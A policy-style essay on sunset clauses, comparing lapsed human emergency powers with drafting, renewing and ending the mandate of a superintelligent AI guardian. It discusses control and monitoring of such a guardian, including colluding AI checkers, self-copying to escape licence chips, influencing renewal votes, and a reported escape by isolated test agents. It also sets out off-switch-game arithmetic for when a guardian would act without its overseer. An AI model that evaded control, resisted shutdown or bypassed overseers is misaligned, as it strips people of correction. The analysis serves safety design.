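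Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that the renewal could pass in 2026 only if it were attached to a larger bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter in which twenty-seven groups objected. If the renewal were attached to the defense budget, members who wanted a warrant rule would get no separate vote on it and could only vote against the whole budget. Warner may be right, but his prediction also supports the groups' objection, because it suggests that an unchanged renewal might not pass on its own. Ron Wyden, the senator who tried to warn colleagues about telephone records in 2011, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

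Section 702 was still lapsed in early December 2026. In late October, neither chamber's version of the defense bill had included a renewal. Negotiators were finishing the final version, and Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that leaders were considering merging it with a bill to fund the government past December 11, when current funding ran out. Merging the two would make it even harder for members to vote no over surveillance.

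### Canada's six-year gap

Canada's Parliament gave police two unusual powers in December 2001. In an investigative hearing, a judge could make someone with information about a terrorism offence answer questions before anyone had been charged. Under preventive arrest, police could hold a person for up to three days to stop an attack, and a judge could then impose conditions for up to a year. Both powers would end on the fifteenth day that Parliament sat after December 31, 2006, unless both houses voted to extend them. Because only sitting days counted, the deadline could not pass while members were away.

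Police had made no preventive arrests by then. Prosecutors had obtained one order for a hearing, in the 1985 Air India bombing case, but the hearing never took place. On February 27, 2007, the House of Commons rejected a three-year extension by 159 votes to 124. The Liberals, who had passed the powers while in government, voted against the extension.

The savings clause was much narrower than the one for Section 702, so the powers ended almost completely on their end date. A hearing could continue only if the judge had already begun to consider the application. Police would have had to release anyone held under preventive arrest whom they had not yet brought before a judge.

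Conservative governments tried several times to restore the lapsed powers, but the bills died when parliamentary sessions ended. The bill that succeeded passed the Commons by 183 to 93 on April 24, 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing. Two days before the vote, Canadian police announced the arrest of two men plotting to derail a passenger train. Police had caught them using ordinary criminal law while neither special power was in force. That weakens the claim that the gap had left Canada exposed, though police had followed these suspects for months, and preventive arrest is meant for cases where the evidence arrives at the last moment.

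The 2013 law again had a five-year limit. In 2015 Parliament made preventive arrest easier and allowed detention for up to seven days. In 2019 it repealed investigative hearings, made preventive arrest harder again, and extended that power for another five years, until the autumn of 2024 unless both houses renewed it. Canadian police have relied much more on the terrorism "peace bond", which lets a judge restrict someone police fear will commit a terrorist offence. This power has no end date and does much of what preventive arrest was meant to do.

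### France's emergency becomes ordinary law

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, as gunmen and bombers were killing 130 people in and around Paris. Under a 1955 law, the French government can declare an emergency for twelve days, after which only parliament can extend it. Parliament did so six times. The emergency let officials confine people to their homes and order house searches without a judge's approval. Police carried out more than 4,000 of these searches.

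On July 14, 2016, Hollande said the emergency would end on July 26. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. A week later, Parliament extended the emergency for six months. The attack bore out Ashcroft's objection that nobody can guarantee when terrorism will end. It is hard to imagine any French legislator voting that week to let the powers lapse.

France's state of emergency ended on November 1, 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that wrote several of its powers into ordinary law. A judge now had to approve house searches in advance. House arrest became an order to stay within one's town and report to the police, usually for no more than a year in total. Officials could also set up security zones around events and close places of worship that spread support for terrorism.

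These powers were milder than the ones they replaced, and the judge's approval was an improvement. But officials no longer needed an emergency to use them, and parliament no longer had to vote every few months. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who co-wrote *The Rhetoric of War* and was by then the UN's expert on human rights and counterterrorism, warned about this before the law passed. The main powers were due to expire on December 31, 2020, but parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. French legislators took almost six years to get from a twelve-day decree to a permanent law, and at each step they could say they were voting for something milder or shorter than the alternative.

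### Britain's permanent law and its milder successor

Britain made its temporary terrorism powers permanent after the threat behind them had receded. In 2000, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, the Terrorism Act replaced the "temporary provisions" that Parliament had been renewing since 1974. A review by Lord Lloyd, a senior judge, had recommended a permanent law even if peace came, because there would be other terrorists.

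The 2000 Act made one important improvement on the temporary powers by having a judge, instead of a minister, decide whether to extend a suspect's detention beyond 48 hours. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 1988 that holding people for more than four days without a judge's involvement was unlawful. But the definition of terrorism now covered violence for any political, religious or ideological cause, and Parliament stopped holding a yearly vote on most of the powers. Only a set of special rules for Northern Ireland still required a yearly vote, and they expired in 2007.

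The limit on holding a suspect before charge rose from 7 days to 14 in 2003 and to 28 in 2006. Parliament had to renew the 28-day limit regularly, and in January 2011 ministers let it expire. The limit returned to 14 days without a vote, and police kept the power to detain. This was probably the smoothest ending of any power in this section, because the temporary law had only added to a permanent one that all sides could accept.

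Control orders ended later the same year. TPIMs, the measures that replaced them, required stronger evidence and could not force a suspect to move to another town. Existing orders stayed in force for 42 days while officials prepared the replacements. All nine people still under control orders moved to the new system, which gave them more liberty and an end date but did not free any of them immediately.

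Parliament then made the milder power harsher. After two suspects disappeared, it allowed forced relocation again in 2015 but also required stronger evidence. In 2021 it lowered the standard of evidence again and raised the maximum duration from two years to five. A drafter who replaces a harsh power with a gentler one should expect pressure to restore the old one, and the gentler law usually makes that easier because it keeps the officials and procedures in place.

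### A checklist for the drafter

The original grant should cover the following points, because the protector and its opponents will bargain over all of them once a lapse is close.

1. How long may the activity continue? The longest savings clauses so far have also been the loosest.

| Power | Legal end | What could continue | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act provisions | March 2020 | Investigations already open | No limit |
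| Section 702 | June 2026 | Collection the court had approved | Until March 17, 2027 |
| British control orders | December 2011 | Existing orders | 42 days |
| Canadian hearings and arrests | March 2007 | Cases already before a judge | Until each case finished |

A drafter can measure the wind-down from the date the power lapses, rather than from the protector's last approval, so that the protector cannot extend it. A 90-day wind-down would have ended collection under Section 702 on September 10, 2026. During the wind-down, the protector should be able to finish what it has begun but not take on new targets. A short period brings back the pressure to renew in a panic, so six months may be wiser for a power that might be stopping attacks. A long period also suits a program that takes time to dismantle. In 2015, for example, Congress gave the NSA 180 days to move away from collecting telephone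 records in bulk.

2. What happens to what the protector has already acquired? Ending collection does not empty the databases. The NSA's general rule lets it keep raw Section 702 data for up to five years after the certification behind it expires, so messages it collects this winter could remain in its files until March 2032. France's Constitutional Council struck down part of the emergency law in December 2016 because parliament had set no deadline, after the emergency ended, for destroying data copied from people's computers when the search had found no offence. A grant should fix such a deadline and keep every limit on searching the data in force until then. Equipment needs its own rule. If interception devices stay installed in a company's network, the protector can restart on the day of any new law, or without one. The drafter can require their removal, or let an outside inspector seal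 them.

3. Which other powers may the protector use instead? The drafter should name the law that applies after the lapse and check whether it is tolerable, as Britain's 14 days were. It also helps to search for other powers that would allow the same act, such as Canada's peace bonds or an American executive order, and to say whether the protector may use them for that purpose. Some preparation for a new crisis is reasonable. In 2011 the British government published a draft bill with tougher restrictions on suspects and kept it ready for Parliament to pass if there was an exceptional threat. Members could examine it calmly beforehand, which would be hard in the week after an attack.

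4. Can the legislature simply enact the power again? A constitution can forbid this for a period, but an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature. A total ban would also be unwise, since Canada's legislators were entitled to change their minds after six years, whether or not they were right. A statute can still make conversion visible. It can require any bill that would restore the act in question, under whatever name, to say so in its title and carry the same end date and review as the original. France's legislators would then have had to present the 2017 law as a continuation of the emergency's powers, and its later conversion to permanent law would at least have started from an open admission.

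5. Can the renewal travel in another bill? Congress extended Section 702 in a spending bill in 2017 and in the defense bill in 2023. A grant can allow an extension in a bill on another subject to last only sixty days, and require a separate bill for anything longer. A separate vote is not enough on its own, since Britain had those and members still could not change the order before them. Members also need the right to vote on amendments, including at least one from the power's opponents. In the House in April 2026, that would have meant a recorded vote on a warrant. Leaders would be most tempted to waive the rule when they expected to lose the amendment.

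## Writing a limited mandate for an AI guardian

Proposals for an AI guardian are seldom as detailed as that checklist. Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny proposal is worth reading line by line because it has both a list of goals and an end date.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AI that would delay the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself far beyond human abilities, until people knew how to make it go well. The Nanny would be smarter than people by roughly as much as people are smarter than apes, a gap Goertzel considered modest. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would watch over humanity until humanity matured, then give up its role.

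He argued from five premises: nobody can halt technology; technology lets ever smaller groups do more damage with less skill; people will become less able to monitor it; an AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good Singularity; and holding technology back permanently would be bad. The last is a value judgment, and it is why the Nanny has an end date.

### The Nanny's seven goals

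| Goal | Effect on the mandate |
|---|---|
| Strongly avoid changing its preprogrammed goals | Limits it, but also blocks corrections |
| Strongly avoid raising its general intelligence rapidly | Limits it |
| Cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Limits it in time |
| Help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Open-ended |
| Prevent technologies that threaten its ability to pursue its other goals | Protects its position |
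| Strongly avoid acts that a strong majority would oppose if they knew in advance | Limits it, with the Nanny as judge |
| Stay open to thoughtful people who say it has misread its goals | Limits it weakly |

Goertzel wrote that the Nanny's goals would include these seven, so the list does not rule out others. None of the seven is to prevent catastrophes, which is the Nanny's main job. The Nanny would have to infer that duty, for instance because an engineered plague would set back the fight against disease. Goertzel offered the list as a rough sketch, but anyone writing a specification would first have to add the missing goal.

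Althaus (2011) shared the article on the forum LessWrong in *LINK*, where a commenter called jimrandomh made the most detailed objections. He thought a temporary freeze on an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard, but only for a short period of testing. Over a longer period, the Nanny's values could drift even if it never changed its goals, because the world would change and so would the definitions it used to understand the world. After two centuries, "disease" might cover ordinary aging or an unusual temperament. The ban on rapid self-improvement also allows slow improvement. If intelligence could be measured on a single scale, a system that improved by 1 percent a year would score more than seven times as high by year 200.

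The goal of abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity doesn't specify the means an AI guardian may use. Courts have often interpreted implied powers generously, and under that approach the goal would justify control over diet, travel and dangerous sports, because such control would prevent some deaths.

The goal of preventing threatening technologies protects the Nanny more directly, because it covers technologies that threaten the Nanny's work rather than those that threaten people. It would rule out private communication that defeats surveillance, and it would rule out an off switch. Goertzel went further when he answered critics who cited Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems tend to seek resources and power. He replied that the argument applied mainly to systems competing with rough equals. The Nanny would have no equals, because Goertzel made staying smarter and more powerful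 than any human for 200 years one of its goals, although that goal is not among the seven.

The majority test is the closest item on the list to a vote, but the Nanny only estimates what people would think. If a strong majority means two thirds, the Nanny could do things that 60 percent of people would oppose. Under Ackerman's rising majorities, by contrast, an emergency eventually ends unless 80 percent of legislators support it. Jimrandomh added that the Nanny could influence the result by how it presented an action, or split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. Some plans would be too complex for anyone to object to, and people might come to trust the Nanny so much that they never objected.

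He also called the Nanny's openness to correction a security hole, because a system that accepts good corrections can also accept bad ones. He thought this openness might work if the Nanny listened only to a trusted group of exceptional thinkers who somehow kept their sanity and values into extreme old age. In Goertzel's version, the Nanny itself decides who counts as thoughtful and whether they are right.

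### Handing over to a better AI

The Nanny's duty to suppress threatening technology conflicts with its duty to hand over control to a better AI. As jimrandomh pointed out, a better AI would be a threatening technology, and preparing one would require research and prototypes. Goertzel did not rank the two duties. A Nanny that put suppression first would have no successor at year 200, but putting the handover first would mean allowing some of the most dangerous research there is.

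Carl Shulman suggested in the same discussion that the ban should probably cover only unauthorized or unsupervised advances. That would resolve the conflict if someone other than the Nanny authorized the advances. If the Nanny authorized them, it would control whether its replacement was ever ready, much as South Africa controlled whether the people of South West Africa gained experience in governing.

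The 200-year limit, which Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, also differs from a sunset clause because the Nanny's power passes to another AI when its term ends, without a vote by a legislature or electorate. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, Goertzel thought the obvious option was to relaunch the Nanny for a couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control that people or the Nanny had devised. He did not say who would decide. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, compared this to Britain's income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and still renews every year.

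A critic asked what would happen if people learned to build a safe successor after only 20 years. Goertzel agreed that they would have to wait another 180 years, and recommended patience. But his wording, "within 200 years", would have allowed an earlier handover, so he was treating a deadline as a fixed term. He answered only "Oops" when another critic asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw in the Nanny soon after its launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

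The end date is optional in the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), whose abstract describes a Nanny that might delay the Singularity or forestall it "eternally".

Much of the argument between Goertzel and his critics concerned his premise that a Nanny would be easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while rewriting itself. The wiki article *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Vladimir Nesov, on LessWrong, thought it might be even harder, and worried that the idea was vague enough for many AI projects to adopt the label without becoming safer. Goertzel found it wholly implausible that a Nanny could be harder, because a system that does not redesign itself avoids the problem of preserving its goals through each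 redesign. He is right about that problem, but the Nanny's builders would still have to get its goals right the first time, and it would control the world under those goals for 200 years.

He responded to the worry that the developers would install a secret override by arguing that rivals who suspected one would probably capture the developers and torture them for the password. He added that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. He accepted that the idea was odious, compared it to government, and asked for a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic.

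### Newer proposals

A more recent forum post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a narrower mandate for an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any person. The United States, China and other powers would build it together to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the rise of competing superintelligences. The post assumes that people have already learned to build AI they can trust. The mandate leaves out the Nanny's most open-ended goal, a general promise to improve human life. But the post later adds other duties, including preventing premature claims to outer space and underhanded negotiating tactics between states.

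The night watchman could improve itself, and would stop anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims except through agreed procedures. It has no end date, and amending its duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers. Any one of them could therefore keep it in place by withholding agreement, a "reverse veto" like the one that kept the Iraq sanctions in place. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives a shorter list of duties to superintelligent watchmen on spacecraft leaving the solar system. They would enforce respect for property rights and bans on destroying the universe and on causing astronomical suffering.

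In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat advanced AI as a new holder of power alongside people, states and companies, and they propose sunset clauses for it. AI decision-making authority would need periodic reauthorization, as emergency powers do, and emergency AI systems, such as contact-tracing apps and expanded predictive policing, would end automatically. They also suggest human overrides in high-stakes matters and a ban on AI deciding criminal sentences or asylum claims.

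The proposal by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suits systems with a definite job that people could take back. But they don't specify how long a mandate should last, who could renew it, or what majority renewal would require. Their comparison with emergency powers is also less reassuring than they suggest, because American presidents routinely renew theirs.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) describes in more detail how an agreement could end, but the agreement would bind states, not a guardian. The states would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the states could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four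 months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build.

When Finke's agreement expires, a limit on AI disappears, which could increase danger. A guardian's expiry could instead increase freedom, because it would remove a power over people. Finke rates a fixed time limit high for verifiability but low for accuracy, because the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies that expected the agreement to end could prepare for the next day, and lobbyists would know when to press governments. A guardian's end date would also be inaccurate and let companies and lobbyists plan around it.

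Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defines "bounded superintelligent authority" as a system far more capable than humans that has a listed domain, that humans can suspend or dissolve, and that must be reauthorized periodically. This is close to the kind of guardian this report asks about, but Rost defines it to evaluate it, not to propose building one. None of these proposals gives an AI guardian a fixed term together with a named body and majority to renew it.

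### A sample mandate

*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that drafting a constitution for a superintelligence could be a useful conceptual exercise. The much smaller draft below assumes that thirty states have agreed to restrict dangerous AI and biology and have set up a council in which each has one vote.

1. The guardian may act only against AI training runs that exceed the computing limit in Annex A without a license, and against the making of pathogens named in Annex B.
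2. It may inspect registered data centers and laboratories, report to the council, and order a site to suspend such work for up to 14 days.
3. It may not use or threaten force, try to influence any vote or public debate, copy or improve itself, acquire resources beyond its allotment, or resist correction or shutdown. These prohibitions grant no powers.
4. Whatever this mandate does not list is forbidden. In doubtful cases a panel of judges decides, and the guardian waits for its ruling.
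5. The mandate ends after two years.
6. The council may renew it three times, for two years each, by 60, then 70, then 80 percent of all members.
7. Six months before each vote, inspectors with their own access to the guardian's records publish a report on its orders, errors and readings of this mandate. If the report is late, the council may only extend the mandate once, for three months.
8. A simple majority of all members may suspend or end the mandate at any time, without giving a reason.
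9. When the mandate ends, the guardian issues no new orders. Inspectors disconnect it within 30 days and destroy its surveillance data within 90.
10. Its duties then pass to the states' own regulators, with whom it must share its findings and methods from the first day. Any AI successor needs a new mandate.

The list of threats leaves out war because nobody has found a clear definition of it. For example, a commenter on the night-watchman post asked whether that system should intervene if Beijing sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. The list also leaves out threats to the guardian itself. The states' police can protect its computers from saboteurs, so it needs no power of self-defense. Annex A will become outdated quickly because, as Finke notes, better training data and algorithms improve AI even under a computing limit. The council must therefore be able to change the annex by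 public vote, and each change should expire with the current term.

The 14-day suspension lets the guardian act quickly but leaves the final decision to human regulators, who must make it before the suspension ends. Fourteen days is a guess, and a suspension that long could ruin an honest experiment. It also could not stop a great power that ignored the order. The night watchman could, because it would warn an invading state and then destroy its weapons if the state did not back down. But a system able to disarm a great power could also defy the council and every state, so drafters have to choose between accepting that risk and creating a guardian that a state can defy.

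The ban on influencing votes and public debate addresses jimrandomh's point about presentation, and matters most in the months before a renewal vote. The guardian may answer the inspectors' questions, but it may not campaign for itself. The night-watchman post suggests that the system could resolve ambiguities by simulating a panel of people. The sample mandate uses real judges, because a simulated panel would leave the guardian interpreting its own mandate. Waiting for real judges will sometimes delay urgent action, although the guardian can still report what it has found.

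The longest possible term is eight years rather than 200. A short term makes sense while both the threats and the systems are changing fast, and a fixed maximum keeps renewal from becoming routine. The danger may well outlast eight years. The states could then use eight years of inspectors' reports to write a new mandate, but they would have to ratify it afresh. Some would be tempted to present the old text as a new mandate.

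With thirty members, the three renewals need 18, 21 and 24 votes, so seven states can block the last one and end the guardian's mandate. Great powers would probably refuse to join a council where they could be outvoted. If they insist on a veto, it should apply only to renewal, not to the simple-majority vote that can end the mandate. A veto could then remove the guardian too early but could not keep it in place against the wishes of the others. Early removal is still a serious risk, since the state most likely to use the veto is one that wants to build what the guardian forbids.

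The power to dismiss the guardian without a reason is an answer to Goertzel's "Oops". The wind-down is short because every order expires within 14 days, which leaves the guardian little unfinished business. The larger danger is a rush of forbidden work the day after the guardian stops. The duty to share methods from the start is meant to let regulators respond, and to keep the guardian from becoming indispensable as the only one who knows how to do the work. The mandate names human institutions as successors so that another guardian does not automatically take over when this one ends.

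All ten lines assume that the guardian would follow them.

### Who would refuse

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would oppose building a superintelligent guardian of this kind. He argues that people could neither understand nor predict AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence beyond ours, so controlling it would be impossible, and it would take power instead of granting it to whoever built it. He wants hard limits on computing power, and "Tool AI" that lacks this combination. He leaves open building more sovereign systems later, when people have the science and institutions to do so safely and humanity as a whole decides to.

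Aguirre's argument would defeat the sample mandate if its guardian needed to be that powerful. He gives good reasons to expect that controlling such a system would be very hard, but they don't show that it is inherently impossible, as he claims. Refusing would be prudent even if control were merely unproven, since a mistake could be permanent.

Others would refuse even a well-behaved guardian. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. Robert Dahl, a critic of rule by experts, thought that no identifiable group had shown the knowledge and virtue that such rule would require. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but its virtue and its right to rule would still be in dispute. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. On his view, a kind and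 competent guardian would still dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions.

Rost brings these arguments together in six tests and finds structural failures in four, even assuming the system sincerely tries to carry out its mandate. Better institutional design might fix two of the failures, which are that the system's scope tends to grow and that everything could fail when the system does. Rost thinks the other two, that people could not follow the system's reasons and that they would remain under its domination, require new political theory.

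His most practical point is that checks can fail together. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace him when his term ends. If a guardian is far more capable than its overseers, each of these checks depends on the same people's ability to judge its work. The guardian could also shape the measures they use. In the sample mandate, the inspectors' report, the council's vote and the power of dismissal therefore amount to fewer than three independent checks. The eight-year end date does not depend on the overseers' ability to judge the guardian, because anyone can tell when it has arrived.

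Rost allows that the analysis might change if several systems checked one another. A commenter on the night-watchman post feared that a single world enforcer would come close to global authoritarianism, and suggested separate watchmen for separate territories so that people could move to whichever territory suited them. That would help people who are free to leave, but it would also let dangerous work move to the most permissive territory.

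Governments have reasons to refuse. Commenters on the same post doubted that any major power would give up the option of invading as a last resort, and the leading AI power would also be giving up its lead. Goertzel had conceded that installing a Nanny would need either unusual cooperation between powerful governments or one party imposing it on the rest. Drafting a careful mandate matters only if governments cooperate, because a party that imposed its guardian would also choose the terms.

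The sample mandate tries to meet these objections by limiting the guardian's powers, but a mandate that limited may not need a guardian. Human inspectors with narrow software might check licenses, chips and laboratories well enough, and Finke assigns the comparable job of proposing relaxation conditions to an ordinary international organization. In that case the states should appoint inspectors and give the guardian's 14-day power to officials. There would again be a case for a guardian if the forbidden work could be finished before any official had time to read the report.

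## Testing whether an AI guardian would keep to its mandate

A guardian worth appointing would catch dangerous work that human officials miss, so it would probably understand that work better than the people who appointed it. Limits on human protectors have depended on five conditions, and a large gap in ability threatens all of them:

1. Someone other than the protector reads the mandate and can stop acts outside it.
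2. The renewing body has information that does not come only from the protector.
3. The protector cannot shape the renewal vote.
4. When the power lapses, the activity stops in fact.
5. People can survive the lapse.

### Reading the mandate

Judges might not be able to check the facts a guardian acts on, even though they could still read its mandate and governments could still give them the last word on its meaning. If the guardian reports that a training run exceeds the computing limit, an inspector can count the chips and the hours. If it reports that ten small runs in different countries are secretly one project, its evidence may be a pattern in millions of records that no person can follow. The judges would then have to trust the guardian about the fact that gives it power to act.

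Drafters could restore this condition by allowing the guardian to act only on grounds that people can verify, like those listed in the sample mandate's annexes. A further clause could cancel any order that an inspector had not confirmed within three days. The guardian could then not act on a threat that only it can recognize, which may be the kind people most want it to stop. It could still report the threat and let the council decide whether to believe it.

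### Informing the vote and keeping it free

Congress renewed Section 215 when most members did not know how it was secretly being used, but once the program leaked, judges and a watchdog board could understand it. With an AI guardian, inspectors could read every record it kept and still miss what mattered, particularly if the guardian wrote the records.

Besides reading about the guardian, the council could test it by secretly arranging small violations to see whether it reported them, or by having an official ask it for help outside the mandate. If the guardian concealed one violation in ten, twenty staged violations would have an 88 percent chance of exposing at least one concealment.

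That figure assumes the guardian cannot tell decoys from real cases. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models stop when told to. Outside judges were significantly less likely to recognize its scenarios as tests when they were made from real developers' conversations than when they were made from standard benchmarks. Decoys copied from real past cases would therefore probably work better than invented ones, though a guardian much more capable than its testers might still spot them.

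The sample mandate also forbids the guardian to influence votes, but even an honest guardian influences them by doing its job. It chooses which dangers to look into, and a warning the month before a vote increases support for renewal more than the same warning a month later. A fixed reporting schedule would help, as would having the inspectors present the findings.

Banning a guardian from persuading people is a weak protection by itself. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that has a reason to deceive its programmers and a penalty for doing so. They expect it to search for ways of influencing people that the definition of "deception" does not cover, because the penalty leaves its reason to deceive in place. A better design would give the guardian no reason to prefer either outcome of the renewal vote.

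### Stopping the activity and doing without it

Section 702 collection continued after the power lapsed because the law allowed it. A better-drafted law could have stopped it, but drafting alone may not stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) warns that stopping one at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and that a capable system may work around the attempt.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. To end an AI guardian's mandate, a council would need to know about every copy of the guardian and every system it had set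 to work.

Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where the system acted on its own and a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means. The classification depends on how well the two models read the reports, so his survey of forty AI laws and other governance documents is firmer evidence. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

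An end date has an advantage over a stop button because nobody has to press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Council members might similarly fail to act against a guardian if each expected another to raise the alarm.

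Whether people can survive the lapse of a guardian's mandate depends on what they can still do themselves. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored global access to the public one on July 1. Customers coped for nearly three weeks, but the models were only days old as products, and Anthropic argued that other public models were comparably capable. After six years of a guardian, regulators might have forgotten how to inspect a laboratory without it.

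The council could test how much the states depend on the guardian by switching it off for one unannounced week each year and leaving the regulators to work alone. Some forbidden work might get past the regulators that week, but the states would learn how dependent they were while they could still change that. If they were unwilling to go a week without the guardian, their threat to end its mandate would not be credible. Congress had the same weakness whenever it feared a lapse more than the president did.

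### AI systems that check one another

If people cannot follow what a guardian is doing, other AI systems might be able to check it. For example, three systems built by different companies could each compare the guardian's orders with the mandate, and an order would take effect only if all three approved it. If each system wrongly approved 10 percent of unlawful orders and their errors were independent, all three would approve only 0.1 percent of unlawful orders.

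The calculation no longer holds if the checkers fail together. If a shared flaw, such as the same gap in their training data, makes all three miss the same 5 percent of unlawful orders, about 5.1 percent will get through in total. Adding a fourth checker would barely change that figure. Rost's warning that human checks can fail together therefore applies to AI checkers too.

Checkers could also cooperate with the guardian. The July incident shows that agents can coordinate when their developer meant to keep them apart. Those agents all came from one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems built by rivals. A more basic worry is that the checkers' jobs might end with the guardian's mandate. If they valued those jobs, they would share its interest in renewal. Drafters can give the checkers separate terms and have them report to different governments. Checkers are probably most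 useful as advisers to human judges, who could ask one system to argue against another's reading of the evidence.

### Chips that stop without a licence

The guardian's hardware could instead make it stop by default when its mandate expires. A chip can contain a secure circuit that lets the chip run only while it has a valid licence, which is a dated message signed with a secret key. When the date passes and no new licence arrives, the chip stops. The guardian's builders could run it only on such chips.

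The process for signing licences can enforce the council's voting rules. The thirty states would each hold one share of the key. A licence for a new two-year term would need 18 shares at the first renewal, 21 at the second and 24 at the third. During a term, the chips would need a new licence every 14 days, signed with at least 15 shares. If 16 states refused, only 14 shares would remain and the guardian would stop within two weeks. The council could therefore dismiss the guardian by simple majority without anyone having to reach the machine.

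Engineers would have to show that the circuit resists tampering and that nobody can falsify the time on its clock. They would also have to keep the guardian from stealing key shares or talking officials into signing. The larger problem is that a guardian that copied itself onto other chips, in ordinary computers, would not need a licence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 report by Anthropic researchers that AI models may be capable of copying themselves without access to a datacenter.

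Governments could close that gap by requiring licences for every powerful chip. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how governments could use controls on specialized chips to enforce a long moratorium on dangerous AI. But whoever signed licences for the world's chips could shut down anyone's computing, and would be another protector that needed a mandate. Licensing only the guardian's own chips seems the better start. It would reliably stop a guardian that had not tried to escape, and escaping would require a deliberate violation that inspectors could look for.

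### Building a guardian that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and must preserve their ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all human values. Governments that cannot agree on what a good world looks like might still agree that they should be able to switch the guardian off.

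Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. Suppose that staying in office is worth 10 points to a guardian, and that its designers make expiry worth 7. If the chance of expiry is 50 percent, the guardian's expected score is 8.5. Now suppose it can cut that chance to 10 percent by influencing the council, but doing so reduces the value of staying in office to 9 points. Influencing the council would raise its expected score to 8.8.

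Making expiry more attractive creates the opposite problem. If expiry is worth 13 points, the guardian can expect 11.5 by waiting. If it raises the chance of expiry to 90 percent, perhaps by doing something alarming, it can expect 12.6 after the same deduction. The guardian gains nothing from influence in either direction only if expiry is worth exactly 10, the same as staying in office, and its estimate of what it could achieve in office would change every day. Soares and colleagues examined several ways of balancing the two values and concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

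### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose that a guardian is considering an order that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

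- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an overseer who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the overseer blocks the order whenever it is bad.
- Deferring to an overseer who errs 20 percent of the time is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

When the guardian is unsure whether an order would do good, it does better by leaving the decision to a fallible human than by deciding alone. But if it is certain that the order is worth +10, acting yields 10, while deferring yields only 8 because the human may wrongly refuse. The guardian then has no reason to accept a refusal, including a refusal to renew its mandate.

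The guardian can do better by acting than by deferring without being certain that the order is good. Let *p* be its confidence that the order is good and *e* the overseer's error rate. Acting is better when 10*pe* > 20(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), that is, when the expected benefit of good orders the overseer would wrongly block exceeds the expected harm of bad orders it would rightly block.

| Overseer's error rate | Value of deferring at 60% confidence | Confidence above which the guardian acts alone |
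|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | none |
| 5% | 5.3 | 97.4% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 88.9% |
| 50% | −1 | 66.7% |

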